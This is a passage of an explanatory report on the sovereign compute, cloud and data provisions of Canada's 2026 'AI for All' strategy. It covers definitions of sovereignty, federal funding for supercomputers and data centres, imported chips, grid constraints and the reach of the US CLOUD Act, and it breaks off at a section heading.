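# Sovereign compute, cloud and data in Canada's "AI for All" strategy

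## What the strategy is and what it means by sovereignty

"AI for All" is the Canadian government's national strategy for artificial intelligence. Prime Minister Mark Carney launched it on 4 June 2026 with Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. As part of the five-year strategy, the Prime Minister's Office announced privacy and online-safety laws, free AI training, work placements for young people, and a target of raising AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034. A recurring theme is sovereignty, by which the government means that Canada should control the computing power, cloud services and data its AI depends on.

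The push for sovereignty comes mostly from worry about the United States. American companies own and run much of the digital infrastructure that Canadians use, and for a long time the benefits seemed to outweigh the risk of coercion. According to an article in Policy Options (2025), a Canadian public-policy magazine, this dependence began to look dangerous when the second Trump administration threatened to cut Canada off from intelligence sharing and raised the possibility of annexation.

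Many critics share the worry but object to the plan. Some doubt that it puts Canadian data beyond the reach of foreign law. An October 2026 critique in the magazine Open Canada draws on First Nations traditions of data governance and raises the question of whom the AI is sovereign for.

### How the strategy came about

The government first held an online public consultation, which ran from 1 to 31 October 2025 and received more than 11,000 submissions. It was the largest consultation in the history of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, according to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* (2026). ISED found that about 35% of participants worked in IT, technology or cybersecurity, compared with 15% in arts, entertainment and recreation. Alongside the consultation, a task force of 28 people from universities, industry, think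 tanks and non-profits wrote 32 reports.

Solomon had given the task force a month. Critics thought it leaned too far toward industry, and on 3 November a group of experts and civil society organisations asked the government to reconstitute it and extend the public deadline, according to a Canadian Press story carried by the radio station CJME. The law professor Teresa Scassa later pointed out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the task force's reports did not appear until early February, while the public got no extension. Scassa argues that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. In the foreword to the strategy, Solomon names First Nations, Métis and Inuit leaders among those the government heard from, but does not say what they asked for.

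In 2017 Canada became the first country to launch a national AI strategy, which paid mainly for research and talent. The 2024 budget added a Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy. Its three parts are private investment, public supercomputers and a fund to help firms get computing power (ISED, *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity*, 2026). The government also tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), but the bill that contained it failed in the previous Parliament.

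The new strategy does not revive AIDA. The law firm BLG, in *Canada's new AI for All strategy*, expects the government to rely on existing privacy, consumer-protection and human-rights law, and on the conditions it attaches to contracts and grants. So no Canadian AI statute defines what "sovereign" requires, and any requirements that exist are in programme guides and application forms.

The full text, ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), has six pillars: protecting Canadians and their democracy, empowering Canadians through skills and culture, spreading AI through the economy, building a "sovereign AI foundation", scaling up Canadian AI companies, and forming alliances abroad. Pillars 4 and 5, on the foundation and the companies, set out the sovereignty agenda. Pillar 6, which ISED groups under trust, is also relevant to sovereignty because its centrepiece is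 the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which Canada and Germany launched in February 2026 to share AI models and digital infrastructure with allies. Solomon has since visited Berlin for meetings on "advancing AI sovereignty", according to ISED's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (2026).

### One small firm and somebody else's computers

Compute, cloud and data are easiest to understand by following one company that needs all three.

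Suppose a twelve-person firm in Moncton wants to sell software that finds wrist fractures in X-rays. Several hospitals agree to supply 200,000 old X-rays, each with the radiologist's diagnosis attached. The firm uses them to train a model that takes in an image and outputs a probability that the wrist is broken. For each image, the training software measures how far the output was from the radiologist's diagnosis and adjusts millions of numbers inside the model to reduce the error. It goes through the whole collection many times.

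Each of these calculations is simple, but there are so many that an office computer would take far too long. The firm needs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Their processing power is called compute. A big cluster of GPUs costs more than a firm of twelve can afford, so the firm rents time on someone else's. It uploads the X-rays to a data centre, pays by the hour, and gets back a trained model. This rental arrangement is called the cloud. The firm usually keeps renting after training, because the model has to run on chips each time a clinic sends in a new X-ray.

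Those chips probably belong to an American company. Shared Services Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), written for the minister responsible for federal IT, says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing. Companies of this size are called hyperscalers. ISED's strategy says that most small and medium-sized Canadian firms have no affordable domestic option for the computing they need, so they train, test and deploy their models on foreign platforms. The Moncton firm's product and the hospitals' X-rays now depend on a company subject to another country's courts.

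### Four things "sovereign" can mean

Suppose the firm's founders read the strategy and decide to buy sovereign compute. They could be shopping for any of four things:

1. Location: where the machines stand. A data residency rule, which requires that data be stored in a given country, is a rule about location. It applies whoever owns the provider.
2. Ownership: who owns the machines, and who owns the company that runs them.
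3. Jurisdiction: which state's courts and agencies can compel the provider to hand over data or stop a service.
4. Say over use: who decides which people may use the machines and the data, and for what.

A firm can have one of these without the others. If it rents from an American hyperscaler's data centre near Montréal, the X-rays can stay in Canada, but the owner is American and an American court can give it orders. If the firm switches to a Canadian-owned provider that also does business in Virginia, the owner is Canadian, but American courts may still have jurisdiction. A Treasury Board white paper from the autumn of 2025 warned of this. According to CJME's report on the paper, providers must follow the law of every country where they operate, so neither storing data in Canada nor choosing a Canadian supplier guarantees that foreign courts have no jurisdiction.

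Carney conflated two of these meanings at the launch when he said that most of the Canadian data used in AI crosses the border or falls under other countries' privacy regimes (quoted in Friesen, 2026, *Canada's new AI strategy is ambitious and the hard part starts now*). The first is a problem of location and the second is a problem of jurisdiction, which a new data centre in Quebec would not necessarily solve.

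Location, ownership and jurisdiction all concern which side of a border something falls on. Say over how data is used is a different problem, which would be just as hard if no borders were involved. Storing patients' wrist X-rays in a Canadian data centre, under a Canadian owner with no foreign business, does not mean the patients have been asked whether a private company may use the images to build a product. It also does not settle whether the hospital, the province, the patients or their community should decide.

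### Whether the government has a definition

The strategy does not define "sovereign" or "sovereignty". The copyright blogger HPK (2026) noted this in *Canada's AI Supposed Strategy* on the day of the release, after "a quick look", and a closer reading confirms it.

The strategy comes closest to defining sovereignty in a test for infrastructure, which ISED says must be "operated under Canadian control and Canadian law" and must not depend on platforms that a foreign government can cause to be restricted or withdrawn. This test is mostly about jurisdiction, and "control" could mean either ownership or a well-drafted contract. Elsewhere, ISED contrasts sovereign compute with data centres that are "foreign-owned and controlled", which suggests ownership, but the goal in the opening vision is only "a meaningful degree of sovereign control", with the degree unspecified. Under the strategy's "build-partner-buy"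 rule, Canada would build key capabilities at home whenever possible and partner with allies or buy existing products when appropriate, so the aim is not self-sufficiency.

The Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, had asked the government to formally define digital and AI sovereignty before funding went out. Its *Submission to the Consultation on Canada's Renewed AI Strategy* called for a definition that officials could apply to practical questions, such as who owns infrastructure, who governs data, and where working with allies is good enough. Without one, The Dais argued, Canada could spend resources on unrealistic infrastructure goals and end up more dependent on foreign suppliers. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had offered to help build Canada's sovereign AI, and The Dais saw the offer as a test of what "sovereign" meant.

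That autumn, Solomon said the government was still working out its definition of digital sovereignty, CJME reported. He also said it means, among other things, that Canadian data is not subject to foreign law. Yet he did not rule out a role for American companies in Canada's sovereign cloud. Those positions are hard to reconcile because American companies are subject to American law, unless encryption or some legal arrangement can shield the data from it.

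It is not as if Ottawa lacked drafts to choose from. A national standard already existed, the Digital Governance Council's *CAN/DGSI 100-8 Framework for Digital Sovereignty* (2023), which gives organisations a way to assess how exposed their data and systems are to jurisdictional risks. Federal departments had also written working definitions of their own. The most complete comes from ISED, in its *Program guide* for applicants who want to build the public AI supercomputer. It calls for "a Canadian-located, Canadian-governed system" and then spells out what that involves. Companies seeking federal backing for large commercial data centres filled in a different form, ISED's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres*, which asks about ownership and data but defines nothing. Shared Services Canada's note to its minister has a third version. Set against the four meanings, the texts look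 like this:

| Federal text | Location | Ownership | Jurisdiction | Say over use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISED, infrastructure test in the strategy | No rule | "Canadian control" | Canadian law; no foreign power to withdraw the platform | No rule |
| ISED, supercomputer guide | Canada | Canadian entities own the core systems or control them by contract | Safeguards to limit a foreign cut-off; no mention of foreign courts | Canadian institutions or organisations decide |
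| ISED, data-centre form | Asks whether all data will stay in Canada | Asks whether a Canadian-controlled organisation will have majority control | No question | Asks who will control the facility or have access to its data |
| Shared Services Canada, briefing note | Any country, if the government keeps control | No excessive dependence on foreign-controlled vendors | Data stays under Canadian jurisdiction | The government decides for its own systems |

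The differences are large enough to change who qualifies. A Canadian university that leases foreign-owned machines on strict terms might satisfy the supercomputer guide but would not meet a rule requiring Canadian ownership. Applicants proposing data centres could answer "no" to the questions about control and data and add a written justification. The Government of Canada's *Digital sovereignty* (2026), a web page for citizens, defines the term more strictly than any of these, as staying in control "instead of relying on foreign companies, foreign systems or foreign laws". Shared Services Canada's definition allows foreign companies and systems, as long as the government stays in charge of them.

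Only the supercomputer guide has a rule about who decides what the machines are for. It gives that decision to "Canadian institutions or organizations", but does not specify which ones or whether the people described in the data have any part in the decision.

### An older argument about the word

Canadians were arguing about "sovereignty" long before the word was applied to data centres. For decades it usually meant independence for Quebec, which the province's voters rejected in 1980 and again, by about one percentage point, in 1995. A much older dispute concerns Indigenous peoples. Canada's constitution recognises three: First Nations, the many distinct peoples who lived across most of the country long before Europeans arrived; Inuit, whose homeland is the Arctic; and Métis, a distinct people descended from Indigenous people and European fur traders, who emerged chiefly on the Prairies.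 Together they numbered about 1.8 million in the 2021 census, or 5% of the population. Many First Nations hold that they never gave up their authority to govern themselves. They regard their treaties with the Crown as agreements between nations, and in most of British Columbia the Crown never signed treaties at all. In its 2004 *Haida Nation* judgment, the Supreme Court of Canada described treaties as a way to reconcile pre-existing Aboriginal sovereignty with the sovereignty that the Crown assumed. A promise of AI under "Canadian control" therefore assumes that Ottawa's control and First Nations' control are the same thing, which many First Nations dispute.

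In the strategy, ISED promises to support "Indigenous self-determination over how AI is built and used in Indigenous contexts". The promise is in Pillar 2, on skills and culture, and the surrounding passage does not use the word "sovereignty". First Nations have their own principles for data about their people, known as OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession), which directly concern who decides how that data is used.

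ISED made the same separation in its call for data-centre proposals, which listed "Indigenous participation" and "Sovereignty factors" as separate criteria. *Canada promotes investment in sovereign large scale AI data centres* (2026), by the law firm Torys, lists the sovereignty factors as ownership, control, data residency and the use of Canadian vendors. Under Indigenous participation, applicants are asked how the project will benefit Indigenous communities, such as through shared ownership, and how they have consulted those communities or plan to. The form has no question about whether the communities will have any authority over the data held in the centre.

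## The government's plan for Canadian computing power

The call for data-centre proposals is one of several ways Ottawa hopes to bring more compute under Canadian control. The government also plans a public supercomputer, pays part of smaller firms' compute bills, and promised in November 2026 to help Canadian AI companies obtain 500 megawatts (MW) of compute. The industry measures compute in megawatts because electricity limits how many chips a data centre can run. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW.

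### Why the government wants compute at home

In Pillar 4, ISED says that Canadian researchers train models on foreign cloud platforms, companies store sensitive data in other countries, and the government's own operations rely on infrastructure that Canada does not own. This exposes data to foreign law, leaves Canadian firms competing on infrastructure they have no real influence over, and sends the rent they pay abroad.

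If the Moncton firm's cloud provider doubles its price, the firm has to pay or switch providers. If a foreign government orders the provider to suspend Canadian customers, the clinics lose the software that day, and the firm can move it only if somebody in Canada has enough spare chips. A Canadian supplier would therefore be worth having even if it were smaller and more expensive than Amazon, much as a hospital keeps a backup generator although grid power is cheaper. It would only need enough capacity for the services whose loss would do the country the most harm.

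ISED adds that Canada is a good place to build data centres because the cold climate makes cooling cheaper and more than 83% of the country's electricity comes from renewable and low-emission sources, mainly hydro, nuclear and wind. These are real advantages, but they apply equally to foreign companies such as Amazon. The argument for Canadian control therefore has to rest on the risk of being cut off, pressured or exposed to foreign law.

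### How build-partner-buy works

To apply the build-partner-buy rule, officials would have to ask whether a capability is key to sovereignty and whether Canadians can build it. If either answer is no, Canada partners or buys. ISED gives no criteria for what counts as "key", or for when partnering or buying is "appropriate", so the best guide to the rule is what the government is doing with each part of the AI supply chain:

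- **Data centres:** build, mostly through Canadian telecom companies such as TELUS and Bell.
- **Servers:** build, at least the final stage. Hypertec, a Montréal company, manufactures systems in Canada as a partner of the American chip designer Nvidia.
- **Chips:** buy. Factories outside Canada make almost all GPUs.
- **AI models:** build and partner. Canada has Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments, and it has the alliance with Germany.
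- **Capital:** partly foreign. ISED lists sovereign wealth investment from the United Arab Emirates in Canadian data infrastructure among the benefits of its partnerships.

The last item shows how loose the rule can be. On its form for data-centre applicants, ISED asks about a Canadian-controlled majority owner, and a data centre could have one and still take Emirati money.

The rule also leaves American hyperscalers a large role. ISED expects Canada's commercial users to need 5.5 GW of AI compute by 2030, though it notes that estimates vary. It thinks hyperscalers will supply much of this, for customers in Canada and abroad, and it welcomes their investment "where it delivers clear benefits for Canadians". It wants Canadian companies to offer a "sovereign alternative" alongside them.

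The government is not trying to keep the hyperscalers out, because its planned data-centre partnerships would fall well short of the expected need. The partnerships that ISED was finalising in June had proposed 850 MW by 2030, about 15% of the 5,500 MW Canada is expected to need that year. The other 4,650 MW would have to come from hyperscalers or from Canadian projects outside the federal process, or Canadians would have to do without it. ISED says the partnerships could eventually scale to 2.3 GW, about 42% of the 2030 need, but it gives no date. If they reach that capacity in 2035, for example, demand will probably have grown and their share will be lower.

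By the government's own figures, Canadian-controlled compute is the smaller part of the market. Whether 15% is enough depends on what runs on it. If hospitals, tax systems and defence had priority, 850 MW might cover much of what they need. However, ISED asked for data centres that serve "a broad spectrum of Canadian clients", and the strategy does not list any services that would get priority in an emergency. Without such a list, other clients could be using all of the capacity when essential services need it.

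Even 850 MW would be a big jump for Canada. Boston Consulting Group puts the country's available AI data-centre capacity at 300 MW, according to BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026). If ISED's figure measures the same thing, reaching 5.5 GW by 2030 means multiplying capacity by 18 in about four years, or roughly doubling it every year.

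### Which money is new

Most of the money behind the plan predates the strategy. The 2024 budget committed $2 billion over five years, according to OECD's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026). Of that, $300 million went to the Compute Access Fund for smaller firms and up to $700 million to the AI Compute Challenge for private data centres, which leaves about $1 billion for public supercomputers. Budget 2025 then proposed $925.6 million over five years for large-scale public AI infrastructure, according to DLA Piper's *Government of Canada launches call for proposals* (2026).

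In the June strategy, ISED promises to "continue delivering" on more than $2 billion of existing investments but doesn't itemise them. The strategy's only new funding for compute is an additional $700 million for the Compute Access Fund, to help small firms rent time in data centres. This is separate from the $700 million for the AI Compute Challenge, which helps companies build data centres.

| Measure in the June strategy | Federal money | New? | Date | Intended users |
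|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public supercomputer | Up to $890 million over seven years | No | By 2031 | Researchers and smaller firms |
| AI Compute Challenge | Up to $700 million | No | None given | Customers of commercial data centres |
| Compute Access Fund | $1 billion in total | $700 million is new | None given for the new money | Canadian firms with fewer than 500 employees |
| Partnerships for large data centres | None committed as of May 2026 | No sum given | 850 MW by 2030; no date for 2.3 GW | A broad range of Canadian clients |

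These sums are small compared with what data centres cost. Bell's planned site in Saskatchewan would cost $50 billion for up to 1.2 GW, or about $42 million per megawatt. If the $50 billion covers only the 900 MW expansion of the original plan, the price is about $56 million per megawatt. At these rough prices, $2 billion would buy between 36 and 48 MW, and 850 MW would cost roughly $35 billion to $47 billion. ISED expects the large partnerships to need investment in the "tens of billions". Ottawa plainly does not intend to pay for most of this, so the plan depends on persuading private investors to do so.

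### The supercomputer

The government would pay for the public supercomputer more directly than for any other part of the plan. ISED opened applications on 15 April 2026 and closed them on 1 June, three days before Carney launched the strategy. According to Torys' *Canada launches Artificial Intelligence Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026), the builder can get up to $890 million over seven years, starting in the 2026–27 fiscal year, to design, build and run the machine.

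Only universities, colleges and non-profits can lead a bid. Companies may join as partners, which makes sense because few universities have built anything this large. ISED first screens each bid for sovereignty, then scores it. Five priorities account for 40% of the marks: more capacity, speed, room to expand, sovereignty and economic impact. A second organisation will run the user-facing side, so researchers can use the new machine through the computing services they already have.

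The rules on sovereignty are less strict than the word suggests. The law firm Torys points out that applicants only have to "prioritize" keeping data in Canada and limit, rather than eliminate, the risk of a foreign cut-off. The firm thinks this flexibility is deliberate, since some research data is much less sensitive than other data. A climate model, for example, probably needs less protection than hospital X-rays.

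As of early December 2026, six months after applications closed, ISED does not appear to have announced a winner. The winner is supposed to offer significant services within 18 months of signing an agreement. If ISED signed one in January 2027, researchers could start using the system in the middle of 2028, well before the strategy's 2031 deadline.

### What the Compute Access Fund pays for

The Compute Access Fund is further along than the rest of the plan. It pays part of the cost of renting AI compute for Canadian-incorporated companies with fewer than 500 employees. Projects must have compute costs between $100,000 and $5 million. A company must have revenue or have raised a Series A round, which is usually a start-up's first large investment from venture capitalists. It must also have a plan to sell its product and a compute agreement already in place.

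Under terms Solomon changed on 26 November 2026, the fund will now cover up to 80% of the bill from a "sovereign, Canadian-owned" provider, up from about two-thirds, and up to half the bill for other cloud services (BetaKit, *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs*, 2026). Under the fund's previous rules, ISED had planned to stop paying for non-Canadian services after 31 March 2027.

Suppose an American provider quotes the Moncton firm $600,000. The fund pays half, leaving the firm to pay $300,000. If a Canadian-owned provider charges the same, the firm pays $120,000. The Canadian provider could charge up to $1.5 million, two and a half times the American price, before the American offer became cheaper for the firm. Under the old terms, it could charge only one and a half times the American price.

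That strongly encourages firms to choose Canadian suppliers, and Solomon says it is meant to create demand that supports investment in Canadian infrastructure. It could also be expensive for the government, which at the break-even price would pay $1.2 million for the firm's compute instead of $300,000. A Canadian provider also has less reason to keep its prices down if it knows its customers get 80% off. The fund's test for "sovereign" is mainly about ownership, so the government would pay the higher rate even if the provider did enough business in the United States to be subject to American courts.

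The fund has been slow to hand out its money. It launched in March 2025, and BetaKit reports that demand soon far exceeded the original $300 million. The first call closed in July 2025, but the first awards, $66 million for 44 companies, came only in May 2026. Another 45 companies got $52 million in November. The awards total about $118 million, which is 12% of the enlarged fund. That is only 39% of the original $300 million, so more money was evidently not the fund's most urgent need. The new call is for health and life sciences, which is the Moncton firm's field, but the firm would still have to meet the other conditions.

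### Who is building the data centres

The government is relying on large commercial data centres to provide hundreds of megawatts of capacity, since the supercomputer and the fund won't. Progress on these data centres is harder to judge.

From 15 January to 15 February 2026, ISED invited Canadian firms and consortia to propose data centres with a planned capacity above 100 MW. It preferred projects with a clear path to completion, Indigenous participation, limited environmental impact and Canadian suppliers. Successful applicants would sign a non-binding memorandum of understanding with the government, agreeing to explore how Ottawa might help. Torys said at the time that the announcement gave few details on how a memorandum would lead to actual support.

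TELUS, a telecom company based in Vancouver, seems to be the only company the federal government has publicly chosen. On 11 May 2026, the Government of Canada (2026) announced that it was "advancing work" with TELUS on a large project in British Columbia, and said it had not yet committed or distributed any funding. The project involves three sites and a second company, Westbank, according to ReNew Canada's *Feds and TELUS advance work to build sovereign AI infrastructure*. When ISED published the strategy in June, it was still finalising the partnerships behind the 850 MW and did not name the companies or say how much each would build.

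Bell's project in Saskatchewan is bigger, but its memorandum is with the province, not Ottawa. Telecompaper's *Bell to expand AI Fabric data centre facility in Saskatchewan* describes this agreement as non-binding too. The expansion would add up to 900 MW in phases to the 300 MW that Bell had already planned. *Bell's Saskatchewan AI expansion rests on a memorandum* (Friesen, 2026) reported that the expansion still needed customers, power and approvals in September. Bell's planned total of 1.2 GW is separate from the federal 850 MW.

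Today's capacity is much smaller. TELUS opened its first "Sovereign AI Factory" in Rimouski, Quebec, in September 2025, before the federal call for proposals, and its chief executive, Darren Entwistle, says the site is sold out. According to Bell Canada, the computing company Buzz HPC has secured 6.5 MW at a Bell site in Merritt, British Columbia, about one-fifteenth of the capacity of a 100 MW data centre.

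The sell-out in Rimouski is decent evidence that customers want Canadian compute at the current scale, but weaker evidence that they would fill sites many times larger, particularly if the hyperscalers expand in Canada at the same time.

### The 500 MW pledge in Budget 2026

The government's latest proposal addresses the customer side of the problem. Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026), released on 5 November, promises to help Canadian AI companies access 500 MW of sovereign compute. The promise relies on "new financial tools, such as backstops and offtake agreements", as quoted by BetaKit.

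An offtake agreement is a contract to buy something before it exists. Developers of mines and power plants often use these agreements because lenders are more willing to finance a project that already has buyers. A backstop is a promise to cover the loss if a buyer fails to pay. Ottawa has used similar tools for carbon capture and mining projects.

Start-ups need this kind of help because they make poor anchor customers. A developer can't borrow enough to build a data centre until customers have signed up for large amounts of compute, often years in advance. A young company with little cash can't make a commitment that a bank would trust. Demand is also so high that developers can choose their customers, and they tend to choose established foreign firms with good credit. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the Prime Minister who helped design the $2 billion compute strategy, called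 this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in an interview with BetaKit.

The government has not settled the details, but BetaKit expects it to gather start-ups into pools and guarantee payment for the compute they reserve. Suppose twenty companies together reserve 50 MW and five of them go bankrupt. If compute is still scarce, the data centre quickly finds new tenants and the guarantee costs taxpayers little. If demand for AI has fallen, it may find none, and the government pays for unused chips. The guarantee could therefore cost almost nothing for years and then become very expensive. Mullin himself noted that current building plans assume a huge increase in demand.

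The proposed data centres would supply 850 MW by 2030 to all sorts of clients, while the 500 MW is the amount Canadian AI companies would be able to use, perhaps spread over several projects. The two could overlap, so adding them could count some capacity twice. If all 500 MW came out of the 850 MW, AI companies would use 59% of it, leaving 350 MW for hospitals, banks, governments and everybody else. If none of it did, the total would be 1,350 MW, or about 25% of the expected need in 2030.

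Start-ups and their advisers have mostly welcomed the pledge. Ali Asaria of the start-up Transformer Lab told BetaKit that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price", which helps explain the welcome. The shortage also limits the Compute Access Fund, because a discount does not help a firm that can't find anything to rent. Jaxson Khan of Aperture AI thinks the pledge could become a strong competitive advantage if Canada gets the terms right. Mullin considers 500 MW a reasonable target, large by today's standards but possibly only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029.

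### Missing dates and details

The strategy sets dates for the first 850 MW (2030) and the supercomputer (2031), so the usual complaint that the plan lacks timelines and detail is partly unfair. But ISED has not set a target for 2027 or 2028 that would show whether the data centres are on schedule, or said what would happen if the private investment did not arrive.

In December 2024, the previous government, under Justin Trudeau, committed $15 billion in debt and equity financing for data centres, hoping to generate $45 billion in projects. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported that the programme never launched. Carney's first budget, in November 2025, did not revive it and contained no new capital for deals with developers. By then, officials were already discussing revenue guarantees and offtake agreements. A year later, Budget 2026 gave a figure for this support, but the terms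 were still being developed.

The government says it needs room to adapt. ISED argues that AI moves faster than any strategy can anticipate, and promises to keep reviewing and updating the plan. A senior official also told The Logic that Ottawa would work out with each developer what incentives and financing the project needed. That is a reasonable case against publishing a standard deal, since a site with cheap hydro power but no customers needs different help from one that lacks power, but it doesn't explain the lack of interim targets. The government could promise, say, 200 MW by the end of 2028 without first deciding which chips to buy or how to finance each building.

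### Imported chips

However much computing capacity Canada builds, the most important component, the GPU, will come from abroad. ISED acknowledges that GPUs are made almost entirely offshore. In June 2026, Bell, Cohere, Hypertec and Buzz HPC announced a deal to run Cohere's models on what they call sovereign Canadian infrastructure. According to Bell Canada's *Landmark deal to further advance sovereign AI in Canada* (2026), Hypertec manufactures the hardware in Canada, but the GPU system uses Nvidia's "full-stack AI platform". The building, network, servers and language model can therefore all be Canadian while the chips and much of the software that runs them are foreign.

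This is a problem for the strategy's infrastructure test, which rules out depending on platforms that a foreign government can cut off. The plan would stall if the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to Canada, as it already does to some other countries, most prominently China.

Still, buying chips is safer than renting them, because a cloud provider can shut off a customer's account in minutes. A GPU in British Columbia would keep working after an export ban, although its owner might lose access to spare parts, software updates and newer models. Owning the chips would give Canada perhaps a few years before its machines fell too far behind, but the country would still depend on foreign suppliers.

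Canada has no plan to make its own GPUs. In the strategy, the government promises to strengthen chip design and fabrication, building on a decision to spin off the National Research Council's Photonics Fabrication Centre, a federal facility that makes light-based components. These components can help move data quickly between machines, but they do not replace the GPUs that do the calculations. Under the build-partner-buy approach, Canada will have to buy GPUs for the foreseeable future.

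### A constrained grid

ISED describes Canada's electricity grid as clean and predictable but "currently constrained", with little power available for large AI projects today. The government plans to double the country's electricity infrastructure by 2050, twenty years after the first 850 MW is due.

Getting 100 MW or more to one site by a particular date is harder than supplying enough electricity nationally. A data centre drawing 850 MW around the clock would use about 7.4 terawatt-hours a year, a little over 1% of the roughly 600 that Canada generates. The full 5.5 GW would use about 48, or 8%. Supplying a single site can require new transmission lines and substations, and enough generation to get through the coldest days of winter. Provinces and their utilities make most of the decisions about power lines and generation. Ottawa can offer money, but it can't simply order a provincial utility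 to connect a data centre.

*The Liberals pledge $52B more to double Canada's electricity capacity by 2050* (Reevely, 2026) reports that Budget 2026 proposes $52 billion more for electrification, including an estimated $38.5 billion to extend tax credits. The credits make it cheaper for companies to build power plants and lines, but they don't shorten the wait for equipment or permits, and much of what they pay for will arrive after 2030.

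In September 2026 Ottawa also published principles for data-centre development. *Canada sets framework for responsible data centre development* (Kervin, 2026) summarises them as protecting people who pay electricity bills, limiting water use, showing local benefits and adding strategic value. Strategic value could matter most for sovereignty, because Canadian-owned data centres and hyperscalers will often compete for the same power. If a utility has 300 MW to spare and gives it to an American company, a Canadian competitor may have to wait years for another 300 MW. Unless provinces reserve some of their scarce power for Canadian-controlled projects, welcoming hyperscalers could therefore delay those projects, a risk the strategy does not discuss.

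## How far Canadian control of cloud services reaches

The operator of a data centre in Canada may still be subject to foreign orders. ISED's infrastructure test covers two such risks. It requires Canadian control and Canadian law because a foreign court might order the operator to hand over data. It also rules out platforms that a foreign government can have "restricted or withdrawn", because that government might order the operator to stop serving Canadians.

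Most Canadian cloud customers are exposed to both. Three American companies hold 85% of Canada's cloud market, according to a report covered in Global News' *3 U.S. tech firms own 85% of Canada's cloud market, report says* (2026). Yet American firms own less than a third of the country's 283 data centres, according to BetaKit's *Canadian cloud providers unite to launch sovereign cloud offering for government*. Both figures can be right because a cloud company can run its own machines in space rented from a Canadian building owner, so counting data centres by owner overstates Canadian control of the cloud.

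### Three quotes for the Moncton firm

Suppose the Moncton firm asks three companies for a price. The first is an American hyperscaler with a data centre near Montréal. The second is a Canadian provider that runs American cloud software on American chips. The third is Canadian-owned, does no business in the United States, and has its own staff run everything on software they can maintain themselves. Its GPUs are still imported. The quotes do quite differently on the strategy's test:

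| Provider | American order for data | American order to stop the service |
|---|---|---|
| American company, machines in Canada | Reaches the data, though it may be unreadable if only the customer has the key | Stops the service |
| Canadian company, American software and chips | May reach the data if the company does business in the United States | Can end licences, updates and repairs |
| Canadian-owned and Canadian-run, no American business | No direct route; American police must ask Canada | Can block new chips and parts |

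The American company fails both parts of the test, while the Canadian-run service passes except for its chips. The Canadian company with American software is harder to judge because announcements rarely include the details that matter. Some software stops working if it can't confirm its licence with the maker, while other software runs for years without contact. A buyer could ask whether the service would still work after a month with no connection to the United States.

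Microsoft sells a version of this arrangement. According to The Logic, the company offers to install its Azure cloud system on customers' own machines, at their own sites. A Canadian hospital that uses it controls the hardware, but Microsoft still writes the updates.

### How American law reaches data in Canada

The American law that worries Canadians most is the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, of March 2018. It grew out of a case in which Microsoft refused to hand over a customer's emails because they were on servers in Ireland. Congress passed the Act before the Supreme Court could rule, which ended the case, according to Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026). Under the Act, a provider must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is outside the United States. The Act therefore still covers files moved from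 Virginia to Montréal if the provider can retrieve them.

Suppose American prosecutors believe a Canadian company's cloud account contains evidence of fraud. They get a warrant for the account from an American judge and serve it on the cloud provider in the United States. The provider's staff copy the files from a machine in Montréal and send them to the prosecutors. No Canadian judge has to approve, and a court can forbid the provider from telling its customer.

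The investor John Ruffolo told Digital Journal that the CLOUD Act lets Washington override any country's sovereignty without notifying its government. Microsoft's explainer, *The CLOUD Act*, emphasises instead that the law does not allow bulk or automatic access, and that investigators must convince an independent court that a specific account is likely to contain evidence of a crime. Both are right but incomplete, because investigators need an American judge's approval but not Canada's.

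The warrant rule covers the content of files and messages. According to Microsoft's explainer, a subpoena is enough for subscriber information, such as the name on an account. Intelligence agencies can also seek data under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which does not require evidence of a crime. Canadians were alarmed when the US Department of Homeland Security sought detailed information from Google about a man living in Canada who had criticised the Trump administration and its immigration agency online (Policy Options, 2026).

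Microsoft says that 0.008% of all the law-enforcement demands it receives result in disclosure of a foreign business customer's content to American police. If it received 50,000 demands in a year, that would be four disclosures. It also says none has involved a public-sector customer. This is good evidence that such disclosures are rare, but it doesn't cover intelligence orders and can't show what a more hostile administration would do.

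### What a provider can contest

A provider can fight a warrant in an American court by arguing that the warrant is too broad or lacks evidence. It can also appeal to comity, the principle that courts should respect other countries' laws, and ask the judge to weigh the American interest in the data against Canada's interest in protecting it.

The CLOUD Act also created a stronger procedure, which gives a provider 14 days to ask the court to cancel or change an order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and compliance would risk breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". A government qualifies only if it has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Canada has none, so a provider holding Canadian data must rely on the older and less predictable comity argument.

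That argument works best when obeying the American order would clearly break Canadian law. ITIF's *From Sovereignty to Control* (2026) therefore recommends a blocking statute, which would let providers comply with foreign orders only as Canadian law allows and require them to challenge orders that conflict with it. ITIF is a Washington think tank that counts large technology companies among its funders, and its proposal would let American providers keep their Canadian business. A blocking statute would still help, but it wouldn't guarantee protection, since the US Supreme Court held in 1987 that a French one did not take away American courts' power to order French companies to produce evidence.

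Canadian providers may face the same orders. Microsoft says the Act can apply to any company with "minimum" contacts with the American economy, including one that only offers services there over the internet. Microsoft has an obvious interest in saying so, because it makes Canadian rivals look no safer. But the Treasury Board's white paper, as relayed by FIPA, gave a similar warning and concluded that Ottawa can keep full legal control only by running a service itself or using providers that operate entirely under Canadian jurisdiction.

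Some companies are still much more exposed to American courts than others. An American court can fine Microsoft or order its executives to appear. It has much less leverage over a Winnipeg company with a few customers in Minnesota and no staff or property in the United States. The Winnipeg company could refuse to comply and give up its American sales, which Microsoft can't do.

### What Microsoft has said

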